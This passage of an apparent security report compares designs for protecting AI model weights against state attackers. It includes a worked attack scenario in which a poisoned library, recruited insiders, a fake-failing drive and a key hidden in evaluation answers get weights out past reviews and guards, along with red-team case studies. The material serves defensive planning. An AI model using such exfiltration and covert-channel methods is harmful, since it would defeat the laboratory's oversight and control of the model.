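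| Tampered hardware | Stops: inspections find crude changes. Slows: shielding and the cap hinder an implant from sending data. Fails: the network trusts every machine in it. | Stops: attestation detects altered start-up software. Slows: the laboratory accepts only listed chips. Fails: an implant beneath the first measurement can use the internet connection. | Stops: inspections and attestation, which catch different changes. Slows: shielding and the cap. Fails: a well-hidden implant can still sabotage training. |
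| Physical entry | Stops: guards arrive within five minutes. Slows: interlocked doors. Fails: a stolen drive is readable unless the laboratory encrypted it. | Stops: encryption makes stolen drives useless. Slows: ordinary locks. Fails: an intruder can attack the memory of a running server. | Stops: guards and encryption. Slows: interlocked doors. Fails: running servers are exposed if the guards are late or bribed. |

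The combined design does at least as well as the others on every route, though its advantage varies. Isolation helps most against boundary flaws and forged identities, which an attacker could otherwise exploit from abroad without putting an agent at risk. Internal checks help most against recruited insiders and poisoned packages, which are already inside the enclave. Guards don't depend on the network design, so a zero-trust laboratory could hire them too.

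None of the designs stops people from leaking what they know, and a software package can corrupt a training run without sending any data out.

### One attack on the combined design

Suppose an OC5 team has three years to steal the weights. It first targets an open-source logging library that the laboratory's evaluation programs use. The team steals the maintainer's login and publishes a new version containing a real bug fix and hidden code. Attackers used a similar route in December 2022, when, according to NIST, a malicious dependency called torchtriton affected PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework.

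The library passes the checks at the ingest workstation because the publisher's signature is valid and the scanners detect nothing. Within a day, researchers are running it on the outer network. The library cannot contact the officers, so they don't know it has arrived. The officers spend a year recruiting an engineer who maintains the job scheduler. He cannot read the weights, but he can look for an agreed phrase in the logs and tell the officers when he sees it.

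The library still has to enter the Weight Enclave, where only signed code runs. The engineer requests the new version, citing the bug fix. Two reviewers miss the hidden code among 6,000 changed lines and sign the new version. The policy engine then works correctly but does not stop the attack, because the evaluation program that now contains the library has permission to read the weights. Accelerators that hid the weights from the host server would stop the attack here, but nobody sells them yet.

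The library compresses the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter, or about 72 gigabytes. The guard permits only "right" or "wrong" for each of the 10,000 questions in a report, so sending the weights out in test results would take more than 300 years at 500 reports a day. Hiding them in a tenth of the text that the 300 researchers read would take about 30 years.

The library therefore writes the compressed copy to a spare drive and makes the drive report errors. Two technicians come to remove the drive. The laboratory's rules require them to shred it before leaving the room, so the officers need one of them as a second recruit. That technician has to shred a different drive while his colleague is not looking, then get the real one past the search at the exit. Drive encryption would make the copy useless unless the library could obtain the key. If it did, it could hide the 256-bit key in the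 answers to 256 questions in a report that the engineer is allowed to read.

The theft fails if either code reviewer spots the hidden lines, if the honest technician checks the drive's serial number, or if the guards find the drive. Even then, the officers could use the library to falsify evaluation results without having to get anything out.

### When layers multiply protection

Two barriers multiply each other's protection if the attacker must pass both and the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. If each fails 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time. Now add a 3% chance of a shared cause that opens both:

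0.03 + 0.97 × 0.10 × 0.10 ≈ 0.04

The total chance that both barriers fail is about 4%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often such barriers fail against a state, but they show where to spend money. Adding a third independent barrier with the same failure rate would reduce the total only to 3.1%, while halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce it to 2.5%.

Unlike an extra layer, an extra route increases the risk, because an attacker needs only one route to work. If each of the seven routes had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be about 7%.

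Shared administrators are a common reason for both defences to fail together. If the same five people run the enclave's firewall and its policy engine, a state that bribes one of them, or takes over one of their machines, may be able to open both. Relying on a single software supplier is another, because one flaw can affect products that look separate on a network diagram. Tools that install software on every machine are especially dangerous. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes a test by CISA's red team, which simulates attacks, where a password left in plain text on such a tool's server led to control of an organisation's whole Windows network.

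Separate logins can stop an attacker who controls one part of a network from moving into another. In a 2023 exercise, CISA's team took over one enclave completely but could not move from there into the organisation's Windows network because it lacked the credentials. The team got into the Windows network separately by phishing, and there it found unsecured administrator credentials that gave it full control.

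Layered defences can also fail when each team relies on another team's layer. *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, a report on fiscal 2022 by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), describes repeated failures in which lower-level units depended entirely on protections run by higher levels and did not know that those protections had failed. A laboratory that neglects checks inside its enclave because it trusts the air gap would take the same risk.

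### Cloudflare's intruder

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has published an unusually detailed account of a suspected state attack on a zero-trust network. The attack began in October 2023, when intruders broke into Okta, Cloudflare's identity provider, and used a token they found there to enter Cloudflare's systems. Cloudflare detected the intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta told it about the breach.

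Cloudflare then had to replace thousands of leaked credentials. It missed one service token and three service accounts because staff believed nobody was using them. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, recounts that an attacker began testing these four credentials on 14 November. The next day the attacker used the token to pass through Cloudflare's gateway, then used one of the accounts to enter the company's wiki and bug database. The gateway enforced its policy correctly, but it could not detect that the token was stolen.

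The attacker read 202 of about 194,000 wiki pages and 36 of about 2 million bug reports, mostly about remote access, passwords and the management of Cloudflare's network. The attacker used one account's administrator rights to create a fake employee account and later to install remote-control software. The attacker viewed 120 of nearly 12,000 code repositories and copied 76 of them to the compromised server. Cloudflare could not tell whether those copies had left the company, so it treated them as stolen.

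The other barriers stopped the attacker's attempts to reach the network configuration, the build system and a server with access to a new data centre in Brazil. Cloudflare credits its access controls, firewall rules and hardware security keys for this. The attack ended after the attacker added a stolen account to an administrator group on 23 November. An alarm went off within two minutes, and staff disabled the account 35 minutes later. The attacker had created the false employee a week earlier, apparently without setting off an alarm.

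Prince and colleagues attribute the intrusion to an unnamed state and compare the result to bulkheads that stop a leak from sinking a ship. Cloudflare sells zero-trust products, so it has an interest in concluding that its defenses worked. But the security company CrowdStrike investigated independently and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. The case is good evidence that internal checks can contain an intruder for nine days, but it doesn't show that they would have held for a year.

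The Cloudflare case is less reassuring for an AI laboratory. Prince and colleagues explain that Cloudflare does not regard its source code as especially valuable, but at a laboratory, 76 well-chosen repositories could contain the training methods. The clean-up also took a lot of work. Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and made the work its top priority for over a month. It even replaced the equipment in Brazil, even though the manufacturers had found no sign of tampering.

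### What the Pentagon's tests measured

The US Defense Department has tested zero trust in ordinary exercises and in assessments of particular products. In the exercises, red teams attack military networks while units carry out their missions. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2023 found that the outer defences of most commands worked, but that red teams generally succeeded once they got past those defences. It also judged that a persistent adversary is highly likely to get through any perimeter, given enough time. These results support putting checks inside the perimeter.

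Some results were better. In fiscal 2022, red teams at two or more commands could not break in, or could not move through the network when the organisers gave them access. The following year, DOT&E described well-defended enclaves that had improved over several rounds of testing and used some zero-trust principles. These enclaves come closest to the combined design, although the office had not yet seen a complete zero-trust system. It also wanted further tests of the devices that pass data between networks of different classification, which include guards like the one at the laboratory's enclave.

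The attackers in these exercises were weaker than a state attacker. DOT&E reported that these attackers had too little time and too few tools, and that exercise rules seldom allowed realistic damage. A network that fails such a test would probably fail against a state, but one that passes might also fail.

Flank Speed, the Navy's system for email, documents and collaboration, is the best-known product to pass a dedicated zero-trust assessment. It runs on Microsoft's cloud, holds unclassified data and has more than 560,000 users. The U.S. Navy reports that the Pentagon's zero-trust office sponsored tests in 2023 and 2024. The second lasted a month and involved Navy and Army specialists, the research organisation MITRE, and Microsoft. Flank Speed met all 91 of the Pentagon's "target" activities and 60 of the 61 "advanced" ones. According to DefenseScoop, a Pentagon official called the outcome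 "very favorable" and said that zero trust can't be assessed in the same way as an ordinary red-team test.

The department tests with "purple" teams, in which attackers and defenders work together. According to the 346th Cyberspace Test and Evaluation Squadron's *Zero Trust Cybersecurity Assessment*, an Air Force brochure, all the teams stay in constant contact, fix the problems they find and immediately test again. This is a good way to improve a system and confirm that its functions work, but a pass does not show whether the defenders would notice a state attacker that gave no warning.

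The department also had little chance to examine the underlying cloud. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E complained that it could not test commercial clouds independently because companies limited access to their proprietary infrastructure. A laboratory can therefore learn little from Flank Speed's score about flaws in Microsoft's own identity service.

Dell's Project Fort Zero is closer to what an isolated laboratory would buy. It is a private cloud that runs on the customer's premises, with zero-trust tools already installed. Dell (2025) announced that the Defense Department had tested it against sophisticated attacks and validated it at the target level. The announcement does not describe the attacks or how long they lasted. An earlier Dell post, *Project Fort Zero*, said that the product applied all 152 activities and would be assessed at the advanced level in summer 2024. Dell has not explained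 why the validation it announced was for the lower target level.

Randy Resnick of the DoD's zero-trust office wants independent, NSA-approved teams to attack each product for three weeks to a month, according to AFCEA's *DoD Implements Zero Trust With Comprehensive Evaluation*. That would be a much better test than a single attempt, but it is still far shorter than the BRICKSTORM intrusions, which went undetected for more than a year on average.

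The most recent results are discouraging for access controlled by software. In August 2026, CISA described simultaneous tests at a government-services organisation and a water utility. Its team took control of the Windows networks and reached the cloud systems at both. The testers read the email of the government-services organisation's security staff and confirmed that they never noticed the intrusion. The utility isolated infected machines within minutes, so CISA had to continue the test as if its team had already broken in.

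Neither organisation applied its cloud access rules to programs as well as people. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026) reports that CISA has never seen an organisation do so in its tests. In an AI laboratory, where jobs and agents make most requests, this would leave most traffic unchecked. A boundary did help at the utility, where the testers reached a server that led to the industrial control network but could not run their software because the server had no outgoing internet connection. Paganini reports that the staff then quarantined the server.

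### NIST's advice and the SL5 Task Force's

NIST's draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, favours zero trust combined with hardware roots of trust (security components such as TPMs), and also recommends confidential computing. It argues that firewalls and VPNs are often inadequate against insiders, stolen credentials and supply-chain attacks. NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September 2026, so the advice may change.

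NIST's draft overstates the protection when it claims that, in a data centre with zero trust, an attacker who has taken over one component still cannot reach or steal the model. NIST cites no evidence for this, though it is true of many components in the illustrative laboratory. An attacker who controls one laptop can read that researcher's code, and one who controls a data-cleaning job gets nothing from the checkpoint storage.

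Compromising one component can be enough if the others rely on it. An attacker could get the weights by controlling the policy engine or the code-signing system, or the identity provider if it also verifies laptops and approvals. The Storm-0558 intruders needed only one stolen key and one flaw to open mailboxes at many organisations.

NIST's list of threats contains another exception, the small management computer in each server. NIST warns that an intruder who controls this computer may be able to move on to the server. If the server has the model in memory, compromising that one component may be enough to reach the model.

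The claim works better as a design requirement that no single component be able to release the weights. The laboratory can test this by listing every component and working out what an attacker who controlled it could take. Even in the combined version, the checkpoint storage would fail if it held both the weights and their decryption keys.

The *SL5 Standard*, by Thiergart and colleagues, starts with isolation through an air gap and an egress cap, then adds identity checks, signed code and two-person approval. It also requires encryptors from two suppliers, following the NSA's "Rule of Two".

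Thiergart and colleagues write for a few laboratories that expect to be targeted by a state's top-priority operation, while NIST writes for AI data centres in general, many of which serve customers over the internet and cannot disconnect. NIST still mentions air gaps for some sensitive data and rate-limited gateways for some high-security sites. Its draft also leaves the building, the supply chain and staff to a separate project, although three of the seven attack routes (the recruited insider, tampered hardware and physical entry) mainly involve them.

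The SL5 order is better for a laboratory that a state wants to steal from. A mistake in an access rule matters less if the attacker cannot reach the system that enforces it. But a walled enclave does not make up for missing checks inside it, as DevLAN showed.

### How AI-found flaws change each barrier

AI is making software flaws easier to find and quicker to exploit. NIST warns that it helps attackers develop and use zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that have no patch yet, and that AI agents can carry out attacks on their own. Defenders also have less time once a flaw becomes public. The SANS Institute reports that in August 2026, attackers tried to exploit a critical flaw in GitLab, which many organisations use to store code, within two days of the flaw's disclosure. A laboratory that patches weekly would have been too late, whether or not AI played a part in those attempts.

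Barriers made of complicated software lose the most value, especially if the internet can reach them. This applies equally to firewalls, VPN gateways and zero-trust proxies. If AI raised the failure rate of such barriers from 10% to 30%, with the same 3% shared cause, the chance that two of them both fail would rise from about 4% to 12%. If one of the two were a hardware barrier that still failed only 10% of the time, the chance that both fail would be about 6%. These figures are also illustrative.

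Buying from two suppliers still helps, but it adds less protection as flaws get cheaper. Needing a second browser flaw might deter a criminal gang if the flaw costs $500,000, the price RAND gives, but would not if an AI model could find one overnight.

An air gap, a data diode and a hardware egress cap remain more effective against a state attacker because they contain little or no software to exploit. The equipment around them is more exposed, since a diode's relays and the guard that checks outgoing results run ordinary programs. The laboratory should keep these programs small enough to examine line by line and use its own strongest models to search them for flaws. This search gives the laboratory an advantage if its models are better than the attacker's and it fixes the flaws they find.

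Faster discovery of vulnerabilities makes the enclave's 42-day patching delay, calculated earlier, more dangerous. The laboratory's route for urgent patches should therefore deliver them within a day or two. That leaves less time for screening, so staff should test each patch on a few machines away from the weights before installing it everywhere.

Two-person approval and guards at the door do not depend on flawless software, but the devices that show people what they are approving do. The separate signing device described earlier is safer than an application on a general-purpose computer because an attacker with a model that is good at finding flaws has much less code to search.
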